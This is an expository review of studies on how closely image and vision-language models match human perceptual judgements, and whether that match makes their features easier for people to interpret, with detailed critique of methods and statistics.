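In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues tested whether networks that classify images better also group objects more like people do. Most of the networks had learned from ImageNet, while others, including the image-and-text models CLIP, ALIGN and BASIC (2021 and 2022), had learned from much larger collections. Across all the networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with people on THINGS was only 0.099.

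When the odd-one-out triplets came from the broad classes of CIFAR-100, so that the labels determined the answer, scores rose closely with ImageNet accuracy. The test format therefore does not explain why better classifiers were hardly any better at predicting which objects people would group together.

Muttenthaler and colleagues then compared networks that differed in only one respect. Versions of ResNet-50 trained with different objectives varied substantially in how often they agreed with people. Networks with different architectures but the same objective agreed with people about equally often, although their ImageNet accuracies varied a good deal. Among networks that learned from unlabelled images, one trained to reassemble shuffled pieces of a picture and another trained to work out how far a picture had been rotated agreed with people much less often than networks trained to match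 two altered views of the same picture.

Training on larger and more varied data substantially improved agreement with people. But among the few image-and-text models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy agreed with people less. The networks' embeddings captured food and animals well, but not objects connected with sport or royalty. A crown and a throne belong together because of how people use them, which is hard to learn from photographs alone.

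Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that scaling alone is unlikely to produce human-like concepts. This is a fair conclusion for networks of that period, but companies rarely increase size alone. A new model is usually also trained on more data and with a different objective, and both did affect agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over the smaller 2.0 Flash on coarse triplets could have come from its size, data or objective.

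### Distorted photographs

Larger networks matched human judgements of image quality less closely. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* drew on a collection of more than 50,000 vision transformers released in 2021, all trained to classify images. The human ratings came from TID2013, which has 25 photographs, each with 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths. The researchers measured the distance between a network's embeddings of each photograph and its distorted copies, then calculated the rank correlation between these distances and people's ratings.

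| Change in training | Effect on agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Larger network | Lower |
| 13 million different images instead of 1.3 million, with the same total number seen | Almost none |
| More passes through the same images | Lower, especially in the largest networks |
| Stronger data augmentation | Lower |
| Stronger regularisation | Lower, especially after many passes |

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of each picture with the label unchanged. Regularisation discourages memorising, for example by switching off random parts of the network during training. The networks with the highest ImageNet accuracy agreed with people least.

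This trade-off is not very surprising, because augmentation trains a classifier to treat altered copies of an image alike. But a uniform loss of sensitivity would not lower the score, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the distances, and halving them all would leave that order unchanged. The larger networks must have ordered the distances differently, for example by ignoring a colour shift that people notice while still responding to noise that people barely see.

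The study used only the output of each network's encoder. Earlier work on distorted images had found the best match to human judgements in middle layers, so a large transformer might still represent blur in a human-like way before its final layers discard the information. The results show that the final embeddings of large classifiers are poor measures of image quality, but they do not cover vision-language models.

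### Silhouettes and outlines filled with crosses

Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues tested whether models can name an object from its outline. Their study, published in the journal *iScience* in September 2026, compared people with more than 200 networks. According to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, a news agency report, they started with 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and produced altered versions that included:

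- solid black silhouettes with no detail inside
- textures, such as fur, with no outline
- many small objects filling the frame, which kept the inner details but destroyed the usual outline

No network reproduced the human pattern across all conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette was left. Models trained on images and text had clearly more human-like accuracy overall, but they lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or the only cue. ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos* (2026) describes the human ability to use overall shape as still unmatched. The news reports do not name the models, so it is unclear how far the result applies to the newest ones.

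In a follow-up experiment, Kato and colleagues filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still easily named the animals and objects, but most of the models failed completely, labelling cats and butterflies "crossword puzzle", "window screen", "chain mail" or "nematode". All four are ImageNet classes, so these answers probably came from classifiers that had to choose one of 1,000 labels and could not answer "a cat made of crosses". Since the crosses are in the picture, such an answer is a misreading only if the target is the outline.

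Classifiers have long struggled to recognise objects by shape when the surface is misleading. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* tested VGG-19, a classifier from 2014, on 40 silhouettes, each filled with the surface of a different object. The network's first choice matched the shape for only 5 of them, and the correct shape ranked 209th on average among its possible answers.

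But most of the models that Athreya and Malladi tested beat people at naming silhouettes, though the test involved choosing from a short list, which is easier than finding the right name among many. Viewing time could matter too, because people in some comparisons see each picture only briefly. University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) also reports that AI tools recognised an outline of a banana and a silhouette of a bear. So the claim that no network matches people on silhouettes holds under the conditions of the *iScience* study but not in every test.

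Further training may close part of the gap. People see a row of separate, aligned edges as one long outline. Doshi (2025) found that standard object-recognition networks do not, but can learn to through fine-tuning. So a network's design does not always make the gap left by ordinary training permanent.

### Training on eight classes

If the objective matters so much, a better one might make human similarity judgements unnecessary. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, replaced ImageNet's 1,000 classes with between 2 and 64 very broad ones. Their main method had four steps:

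1. They ran the ImageNet training pictures through an existing network, such as CLIP, and found the direction along which the embeddings varied most.
2. They split the pictures into two halves at the median along that direction.
3. They did the same for the direction with the next most variation, and so on. With n splits, this gives 2ⁿ classes.
4. They trained a new network from scratch to predict the class of each picture.

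With three splits, for example, a picture might be above the median on the first direction, below it on the second and above it on the third, which puts it in one of eight classes. The label carries three bits of information, compared with about ten bits when there are 1,000 equally common classes.

Most of the experiments used a small network similar to AlexNet, a design from 2012. Mehta and Bonner measured how different each pair of THINGS objects was in the network's embedding and in a summary of the human judgements, then calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of differences. The network trained on eight classes derived from CLIP correlated more strongly with the human judgements than any pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP itself and the 2025 model DINOv3.

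For 82 per cent of the objects, the network trained on coarse labels agreed with people more than the same network trained on 1,000 classes. Coarse labels on about 10,000 images were enough to produce closer agreement than 1,000-class training on the full set of roughly a million. Coarse training also produced at least as much agreement as 1,000-class training in ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, although Mehta and Bonner trained only one network of each type for each number of classes.

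None of these networks was trained on similarity judgements, but their labels could still carry information from people. CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, so its main directions may reflect people's broad categories. Mehta and Bonner found similar trends with labels derived from other networks, including AlexNet, which had learned from ImageNet's labels. They also defined eight classes by combining three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A language model sorted the 1,000 ImageNet classes into these eight by name, and people checked the results. On THINGS, training with these eight classes also beat training with all 1,000, though it did slightly worse than training with the CLIP-based labels.

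The three distinctions came from research on how human vision organises objects, so people still guided the training, but with far less human input than millions of judgements would require. Coarse classes were not enough on their own, since networks trained on classes based on pixel properties such as brightness matched brain responses less well than an untrained network did.

Mehta and Bonner's measure of agreement also favours networks that separate broad classes. If the 1,854 objects in THINGS fell into ten equal groups, about 90 per cent of all pairs would contain objects from different groups. A network could then score well by separating animals from vehicles, even if it represented the similarities among animals poorly. Mehta and Bonner reported an advantage within each of ten categories, but they scored each animal on its similarity to all the other objects, not just to other animals.

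The fine triplets in Levels would be a harder test. The comparison models had all learned from labels, captions or unlabelled images, so the results also don't show whether coarse training can match AligNet. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that people can recognise many narrow categories, which requires more learning than a few broad distinctions provide. Still, their result suggests that a model can learn people's broad groupings without human similarity judgements.

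### How vision-language models compare rocks

Newer models may also have learned how people judge appearance. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, asked models to rate the visual similarity of two rocks from 1 to 9. Each model rated all 64,620 pairs of 360 photographs from 30 geological categories.

Sanders and colleagues then used multidimensional scaling to turn the ratings into eight-dimensional maps with similar rocks close together. They rotated each map and stretched its axes to fit a human map as closely as possible, then calculated the correlation on each dimension. The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025.

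| Dimension | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Grain size | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Roughness | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Shininess | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Organisation | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Strength of colour | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Red–green hue | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Possibly shape | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Hue separated the kinds of model most clearly. A version of CLIP reached only 0.09, and ResNet-50 only 0.009. GPT-4o reached 0.32 with eight dimensions and 0.80 with ten, so its low first score seems to come partly from the eight-dimension limit. More dimensions always make a close fit easier, but with 360 rocks, two extra dimensions could not produce such a large gain by chance.

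Larger models tended to match human judgements of category similarity more closely, with notable exceptions. The result for distorted photographs was the opposite.

Sanders and colleagues also used the maps to predict how people would sort 120 rocks into ten categories after some training. Their formula assumes that people compare a new rock with the examples they remember. The similarity of rocks i and j is

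s_ij = e^(−c d_ij)

where d_ij is their distance on the map and c controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The more similar a rock is to the remembered examples of a category, the more likely people are to choose that category. Suppose c is 1 and each of two categories has one example, at distances of 1 and 2 from the new rock. The similarities are 0.37 and 0.14, so in the simplest version of the formula, people choose the nearer category 73 per cent of the time.

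The maps of 360 rocks based on ratings from GPT-4o and Llama 4 predicted people's answers better than the map based on human ratings. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the models captured a version of human perception with the noise removed. However, the human map was at a disadvantage because most pairs had ratings from only one or two people. The result shows that a model's ratings can be more useful than a small number of human ones, but not that the models would beat a map based on many human ratings per pair.

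Rocks are also a narrow subject, and the models were prompted directly about visual similarity. Their unprompted embeddings might arrange the same rocks differently. Still, without fine-tuning on the rock ratings, the models reproduced most of the dimensions that people use.

### Learning from the images alone

Some kinds of agreement with human judgements may not require labels or text. Hernández-Cámara, Malo and Laparra (2025), in *From Images to Perception*, trained a network called PerceptNet to encode and then reconstruct about 200,000 ImageNet photographs. In other versions, the network had to remove noise or blur, or to keep most of its internal signals close to zero.

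The comparison between the network and people used the same distortion ratings as the vision-transformer study. Agreement was highest at the end of the encoder, the part designed to resemble the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. It rose with the amount of noise the network had to remove, peaked at a standard deviation of about 0.1, and then fell. Small amounts of blur and moderate sparsity also increased agreement, while larger amounts reduced it.

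The training used no human ratings, but the network's design came from knowledge of the eye and brain, so some of its agreement with people may come from the design rather than the training. Testing the same network before training would show how much, but Hernández-Cámara and colleagues do not report this comparison. Human ratings are also still needed to find the noise level at which the trained network agrees most with people.

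The vision transformers and PerceptNet differ in design, size and data as well as objective. The networks that Chang Ortega and colleagues trained with different mixtures of two goals avoid this problem, because all 11 had the same architecture and data. Training maximised

L = α r L_G + (1 − α) L_D

L_D is the reward for predicting labels, and L_G is the reward for modelling the images. The factor r keeps the two on a comparable scale. The weight α sets the balance between them, from labels only at 0 to images only at 1.

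A mixture was best on all six benchmarks: ClickMe maps, shape bias, distorted patches, judgements of gloss, uncertainty about small photographs, and errors on altered images. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nine of the 11 settings are mixtures. If the best setting were random each time, it would be a mixture on all six benchmarks about 30 per cent of the time. The best settings were often near 0.5, which is more persuasive.

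Training on different data can also close a gap that remains after training on ordinary photographs. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) report that networks trained on sequences of views, together with information about the viewer's movement, are the first to match human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional shape. The improvement came from a kind of experience that people also have, though the networks may still make different mistakes from people.

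### How much depends on the measure

Much of the conflict between these results disappears once the tests are separated.

| Test | What people judge | Models | Effect of larger size |
|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | Which object belongs least with the others | Image networks and image-and-text models up to 2022 | No consistent effect |
| TID2013 | How bad a distortion looks | Vision transformers from 2021 | Less agreement |
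| Rocks | How alike two rocks look | Vision-language models from 2024 and 2025 | Usually more agreement |

A network could improve on one of these tests and get worse on another. For example, further training might move its representation of a blurred picture of a cat closer to that of the sharp original, and both closer to that of a dog. The network would then agree more with people who pick the car as the odd one out among a cat, a dog and a car, but less with people who rate the blurred picture as badly damaged.

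The tests in the table used different models, so the table cannot show that the measure explains all the differences in results. No one tested all the 2021 transformers on the rock pairs, or Llama 4 on the TID2013 photographs. The silhouette tests also differ in requiring a model to produce the right name as well as a human-like arrangement of images.

Making an image classifier larger does not reliably bring it closer to human perception, and can move it further away. A suitable training objective or better data can close part of the gap without training on human similarity judgements, at least for broad categories and some judgements of appearance. No single training method has yet closed the gap on all the tests.

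### An experiment that would decide the matter

Training on human judgements is a stopgap only if its benefit disappears as models improve. Testing this requires comparing two versions of each model, across several sizes and generations. One version would learn from human judgements, and the other would train on the same images for the same length of time, but with answers from a teacher model never fitted to such judgements.

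The AligNet study made this comparison for models from roughly one period. On coarse triplets, the human data added about 12 to 19 points, and the ImageNet classifier gained least. These models differ in too many ways to show a trend, but the results give no sign that the better-trained models needed human data less.

Both versions of each model would need to take every test, including broad and fine odd-one-out choices, distorted photographs and silhouettes. Some of the pictures already exist. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) used a collection that shows the same 36 ImageNet classes as line drawings, dotted outlines and silhouettes. A third version, trained on coarse classes, would show whether human guidance that is easier to collect works as well. It would need a control trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes randomly sorted into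 eight groups.

Suppose training on human judgements adds 15 points to a model's score on a test in one generation, 6 in the next and none in the third, and by then the model trained without them has reached the noise ceiling. The training would then have been a stopgap for that test. If the benefit instead stays near 15 points while classification keeps improving, waiting for better models will not close the gap. The result could easily differ between tests with distorted photographs and tests with odd-one-out choices.

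To test whether the gap closes without training on human judgements, researchers would have to collect new judgements for each generation of models. The judgements in THINGS have been public for years, and a model that had seen them during training would appear to have closed the gap on its own.

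## What a closer match to people shows about the inside of a model

A model that reached the noise ceiling on every test could still arrive at its answers differently from people. Many researchers who train models on human judgements also hope that the models will come to represent images as people do and so become easier for people to understand, but these two hopes need separate evidence.

### Performance and competence

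In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between what a system knows (competence) and what it does when tested (performance). For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they look longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on something. They seem to expect unsupported objects to fall, but their poor control of their hands hides this knowledge.

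People and machines can give different answers despite similar competence, or the same answers for different reasons. Firestone mostly discusses the first case. For example, some classifiers confidently label certain patterns of noise "crossword puzzle", which nobody would say unprompted. But a classifier has to pick a label from a fixed list. When people had to choose between "crossword puzzle" and random alternatives such as "bagel", they agreed with the classifier more often than chance.

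Fair testing can also confirm a difference between people and networks. Nine networks scored at or near chance when judging whether two abstract shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Firestone takes this as a real gap in competence, because people and networks had the same two answers to choose from. The gap may still not apply to every network of that type. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, argue that visual reasoning might not require feedback connections, contrary to earlier suggestions.

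Retraining changes what a network knows, so a network that classifies by shape after training on repainted images may not have been able to do so before. Firestone therefore goes too far in concluding from these results that networks could use shape all along but had no reason to. Mummadi and colleagues have better evidence of an existing but unused ability, since they doubled a network's shape-based answers just by rescaling and shifting its internal signals.

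A model trained on human judgements learns to give human answers, but those answers alone don't show whether it has learned to represent images as people do. The risk of a misleading match is high in the odd-one-out task, where every answer is one of three images and very different embeddings can lead to the same choice.

### A test with a known answer

Researchers often compare models by fitting each one to human judgements and treating the best predictor as the most human-like. Nobody can check the result directly, because nobody knows exactly how people represent the images. Avitan and Golan therefore replaced the people with a model, so that they knew the right answer in advance:

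1. They fitted a linear transform to each of 20 vision models, using about 4.5 million THINGS judgements.
2. They chose one of the fitted models and drew simulated answers from its probabilities, as if it were a crowd of participants.
3. They took all 20 models in their original form and fitted each one to the simulated answers.
4. They checked which model best predicted further simulated answers about new images. The method succeeds if this is the model that produced them.

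They ran 600 simulations for each amount of data, 30 with each of the 20 models as the source, so guessing would identify the source 5 per cent of the time.

| Simulated judgements used for fitting | Correct identifications (per cent) |
|---|---|
| A few thousand | under 20 |
| 100,000 | under 50 |
| 4.2 million | under 80 |

With ten more models to choose from, accuracy levelled off near 70 per cent. The method also did poorly at the easier task of identifying whether the source had learned from labels, unlabelled images or images with text. Even with 4.2 million judgements, the best predictor had the same type of training as the source only 73.7 per cent of the time.

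These percentages depend on which models are compared. Real studies are also harder in one respect, because the human visual system is never among the candidates. If a method often picks the wrong model even when the right one is available, there is little reason to trust its choice in these studies.

### Why a flexible fit hides differences

Suppose two models represent each image by two numbers, the first for green surfaces and the second for animals. Model A emphasises green and model B emphasises animals. Fitting multiplies A's first number by 0.25 and its second by 2.

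| Image | Model A | Model B | Model A after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | (2, 1) | (0.5, 2) | (0.5, 2) |
| Fern | (2, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Cat | (0, 2) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |

When similarity is measured by the plain sum of products, model A before fitting pairs the lizard with the fern and picks the cat as the odd one out, while model B pairs the lizard with the cat and picks the fern. After fitting, A gives the same answers as B, so no number of odd-one-out choices could distinguish them.

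If the fitted version of A produced the simulated answers, B could predict them better than the original A, because B already has the right arrangement and A has to learn it again from a limited number of noisy answers. Avitan and Golan found this pattern in the real models. The more a model's embeddings had changed during fitting, the better other models did at predicting its answers, compared with the model itself. Four of the 20 models ranked, on average, below second place at predicting their own answers. One version of CLIP repeatedly came first at predicting other models' answers.

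A likely cause of the errors is that fitting makes the models more alike. In all 20, it moved the similarities between images closer to those in VICE, the statistical summary of human choices that AligNet also uses. The models that Avitan and Golan often failed to identify had started further from VICE and had to change more. The number of adjustable weights does not explain the errors, since accuracy did not improve when every model had the same number.

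Restricting the fit makes the models easier to tell apart but worse at predicting people's judgements. With the full transform, several models came close to the noise ceiling on the real THINGS judgements, and none was significantly better than the rest. Avitan and Golan suggest testing models on images chosen because the models' predictions for them differ, or limiting the transform to changes with some biological justification.

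AligNet changes a model far more than a linear transform does, and it also makes different models perform alike. On coarse triplets, the students' scores spanned about 22 points before training and about 3 afterwards. The later scores are therefore almost useless for telling which original model was most like people, but they do describe the new models correctly, because fine-tuning changes the embeddings. To show that the change goes beyond the answers the models were trained to give, researchers need a measure that the training did not target, such as the match between the students' uncertainty and people's response times.

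### Features that models share

Aligned models also become more like other models. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 models on 22,248 photographs from THINGS. For each model, they calculated the similarities between the photographs and summarised them in 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a number of zero or more, which might be high for food in one dimension and for round metal objects in another.

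They then matched each dimension with its counterpart in every other model. A dimension's universality is the average of its squared cosine similarities to these counterparts, corrected for chance. For example, cosine similarities of 0.8 in one model and 0.2 in another give a universality of (0.64 + 0.04)/2, or 0.34, before the correction. The highest universality among the 8,100 dimensions was 0.54.

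People looked at the top photographs for 1,059 of these dimensions and said what the photographs had in common. They found no pattern in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with only 4 per cent of the most universal ones. The most universal dimensions mostly grouped photographs by meaning. Models whose dimensions were more universal on average also matched people's judgements on THINGS more often. Neither a model's size nor its ImageNet accuracy predicted its universality.

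Mahner and colleagues also compared nine AligNet models with their original versions. Universality rose in eight of the nine. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | Original | AligNet |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | 0.203 | 0.258 |
| Agreement with human choices on THINGS (per cent) | 48.0 | 57.9 |
| Correlation between predicted and actual macaque brain activity | 0.352 | 0.404 |

The recovery problem does not apply to the rise in universality, because Mahner and colleagues measured universality from the models' own similarities, without fitting anything to people or brains. They compared the nine AligNet models with the 162 reference models and not with one another, so the rise does not just reflect the nine becoming alike by learning from the same teacher. The teacher's own strengths could still be the cause, since they did not test students of the unadjusted teacher.

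The gain on THINGS is also real, since the test fitted nothing to the human choices, but it is what the training was for.

The brain result is harder to interpret. The recordings came from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques, and a separate regression predicted the activity at each recording site from a model's 50 dimensions. The AligNet dimensions therefore contain more information useful for predicting this activity. But each regression fits its own weights to the dimensions, so the result doesn't show that the model arranges images as the macaque brain does. Bosch and colleagues note that very different networks predict brain activity about equally well, especially when the mapping is flexible. Avitan and Golan caution that their simulations cover only behaviour and cannot show how serious the problem is for brain data.

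Mahner and colleagues suggest that brains, behaviour and models converge on the same conceptual structure. Another explanation, the Umwelt hypothesis, is that they agree because they face similar demands. One of Mahner and colleagues' comparisons fits this explanation better. Among four networks with the same design and objective, the one trained only on faces had a universality of 0.056, compared with 0.106 for the one trained on ImageNet. The training sets also differed in size, so the comparison is only suggestive.

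The convergence is also incomplete. Dimensions found in only one model contributed about as much to the similarities between photographs in that model as the shared dimensions did. An engineer who examined only the shared dimensions would miss much of what distinguishes photographs inside the model.

### Testing whether people understand a model's features

Agreement with people might make a model easier to understand even if it processes images differently. To test this, researchers first need to divide the model's embeddings into parts small enough to show someone. Single neurons are a poor choice because, as Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2026) explain in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, a network may use one neuron for several features so that it can represent more features than it has neurons. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders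 to break the embeddings into features, as Agate did with the duck-rabbits.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare six vision transformers. Two of them, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained on labelled images. The other four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) were about the size of ViT-B and were foundation models, which are trained for general use and then adapted to many tasks.

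For each of 559 ImageNet photographs, the researchers took the three features that most influenced the model's classification. They illustrated each feature with a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heat maps of where it was active. Participants then either clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active (the "where" task) or described the feature in a short sentence (the "what" task). The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

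An older test asked people which of two new photographs would activate a feature. They could often answer by elimination, without understanding the feature. When Colin and colleagues replaced the informative example images with nearly useless ones, participants were still right 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Comparing the models' original scores with these baselines reversed the models' ranking.

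The score for a click depends on p, the share of pixels that are no hotter on the heat map than the clicked one, and on m, the same share for a pixel of average heat:

score = 0.5 − 0.5 (m − p)/m, if p is less than m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

If m is 0.70, a click with a p of 0.94 scores 0.9 and one with a p of 0.35 scores 0.25. A click on a spot of average heat scores 0.5 whether the feature covers a small area or most of the picture.

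For the "what" task, CLIP measured how well each description fitted the feature's most active image regions, with a chance level of 0.19. A language model measured how closely different people's descriptions of the same feature agreed. The last two columns give the models' agreement with human similarity judgements, which Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) report in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*

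| Model | Where (per cent) | What: fit | What: agreement between people | Match to people on THINGS (per cent) | Match to people on NIGHTS (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 47.5 | 85.2 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 50.6 | 83.9 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 41.9 | 86.8 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 43.3 | 87.8 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 50.7 | 83.5 |
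| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 40.8 | 85.1 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on both tasks. People felt most confident about DINOv2's features, even though they located those least accurately.

The size of the gap depends on how the researchers draw the heat maps. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with a different kind of map, ViT-B still came first with 73.8 per cent, but DINOv3 was close behind with 72.4 and CLIP with 72.2. ViT-S fell to 69.2 per cent, below both. ViT-B's lead over DINOv2 and SigLIP is therefore better supported than its lead over DINOv3 and CLIP.

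The autoencoders could also affect the comparison. When the researchers retrained each one from a different random start, only about half the features for CLIP and DINOv3 reappeared in a similar form. Leaving out the unstable features changed each model's "where" score by at most 3.3 points, which suggests that the instability had little effect on those scores. The features also captured only part of each embedding, accounting for about 72 per cent of the variation in ViT-B's embeddings and 90 per cent in SigLIP's. People therefore judged a less complete set of features for ViT-B, the model that came first.

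### What goes with understandable features

Agreement with people on THINGS, which mostly tests broad categories, correlated at 0.84 with the "where" score. The correlation for agreement on NIGHTS, which tests appearance, was −0.41 and not statistically different from zero. Colin and colleagues conclude that models are easier to understand when they organise images into the broad categories that people use. Matching people on fine visual detail seems not to affect how easy a model is to understand.

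This correlation covers only six models. The paper calls 0.84 a rank correlation, but the published scores give that value only as an ordinary correlation. Their rank correlation is 0.77, and six unrelated pairs of scores would produce one at least that strong about one time in ten. The coarse triplets in Levels gave a weaker, non-significant result of 0.71 for the "where" score. The researchers also tried several other properties, including accuracy and agreement with human maps of important regions, so one or two strong correlations could appear by chance.

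Locality, the degree to which a feature is active in a small area instead of across the whole picture, had the strongest correlation, at 0.91 for the "where" score and 0.99 for how well the descriptions fitted. A small, well-defined area gives people something to point at and name. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that locality and agreement on broad categories may vary together, and six models are too few to separate them.

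The conference abstract with the THINGS and NIGHTS figures does not add independent evidence. It covers the same six models but only the "where" task, with 228 participants, and reports the same test statistic for the differences between models.

### The same model before and after training

A stronger test is to change a model's agreement with people and measure whether its features become easier to understand. *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), a workshop paper, does this by comparing DINOv2 with a version fine-tuned on NIGHTS. It analyses responses from 119 people on the "where" task.

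| Model | Match to people on NIGHTS (per cent) | ImageNet accuracy (per cent) | Where (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 71.2 |
| DINOv3 | 87.8 | 83.9 | 78.1 |
| DINOv2 tuned on NIGHTS | 95.5 | 77.0 | 86.8 |

Fine-tuning DINOv2 raised its "where" score by nearly 16 points. Because the original and fine-tuned versions share an architecture and initial training, this is the best evidence so far that training on human judgements can make a model's features easier to understand.

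It is also hard to reconcile with the six-model study, in which agreement on NIGHTS did not matter. One explanation is that the six models scored so similarly on NIGHTS, between 83.5 and 87.8 per cent, that the study could not have detected a benefit that appears only at higher scores. Another is that fine-tuning may have helped by making features more local, regardless of its effect on the model's categories. In the workshop study, Colin and colleagues observed that the tuned model's features covered smaller areas and depended less on the surroundings.

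The result is even harder to explain by agreement on broad categories. Fu and colleagues found that tuning on NIGHTS lowered most models' agreement with people on THINGS. The workshop paper does not report the tuned DINOv2's agreement on THINGS, but if it also fell, the model's features became easier to locate while its broad categories became less like people's.

The study also doesn't show whether the human answers caused the improvement. Fine-tuning on the same pictures with shuffled answers might also have produced smaller features. Because the study used only the "where" task, it doesn't show that people understood what the features meant. A person can learn that a feature is always active at the edge of an animal's ear without knowing what the model detects there. The two tasks gave similar rankings of the six models, but fine-tuning might affect results on each task differently.

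Neither study of features included an AligNet model, although the six-model study recommends training on odd-one-out judgements as a promising way to make features easier to understand. Mahner and colleagues found that AligNet made models more universal and that people could interpret universal dimensions more easily, which is a reason to expect this training to work. But their raters labelled dimensions from the 162 reference models, not the AligNet models. To test the idea directly, people could do both tasks with features from AligNet students and from students of the unadjusted teacher.

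Making features easier may also reduce a model's accuracy. The tuned DINOv2 lost 7 points of ImageNet accuracy, and Colin and colleagues suggest that losing surrounding context caused the drop. DINOv3, whose original training encourages local features, kept its accuracy and scored 7 points higher than DINOv2 on the "where" task, but that difference was not statistically significant in the workshop study.
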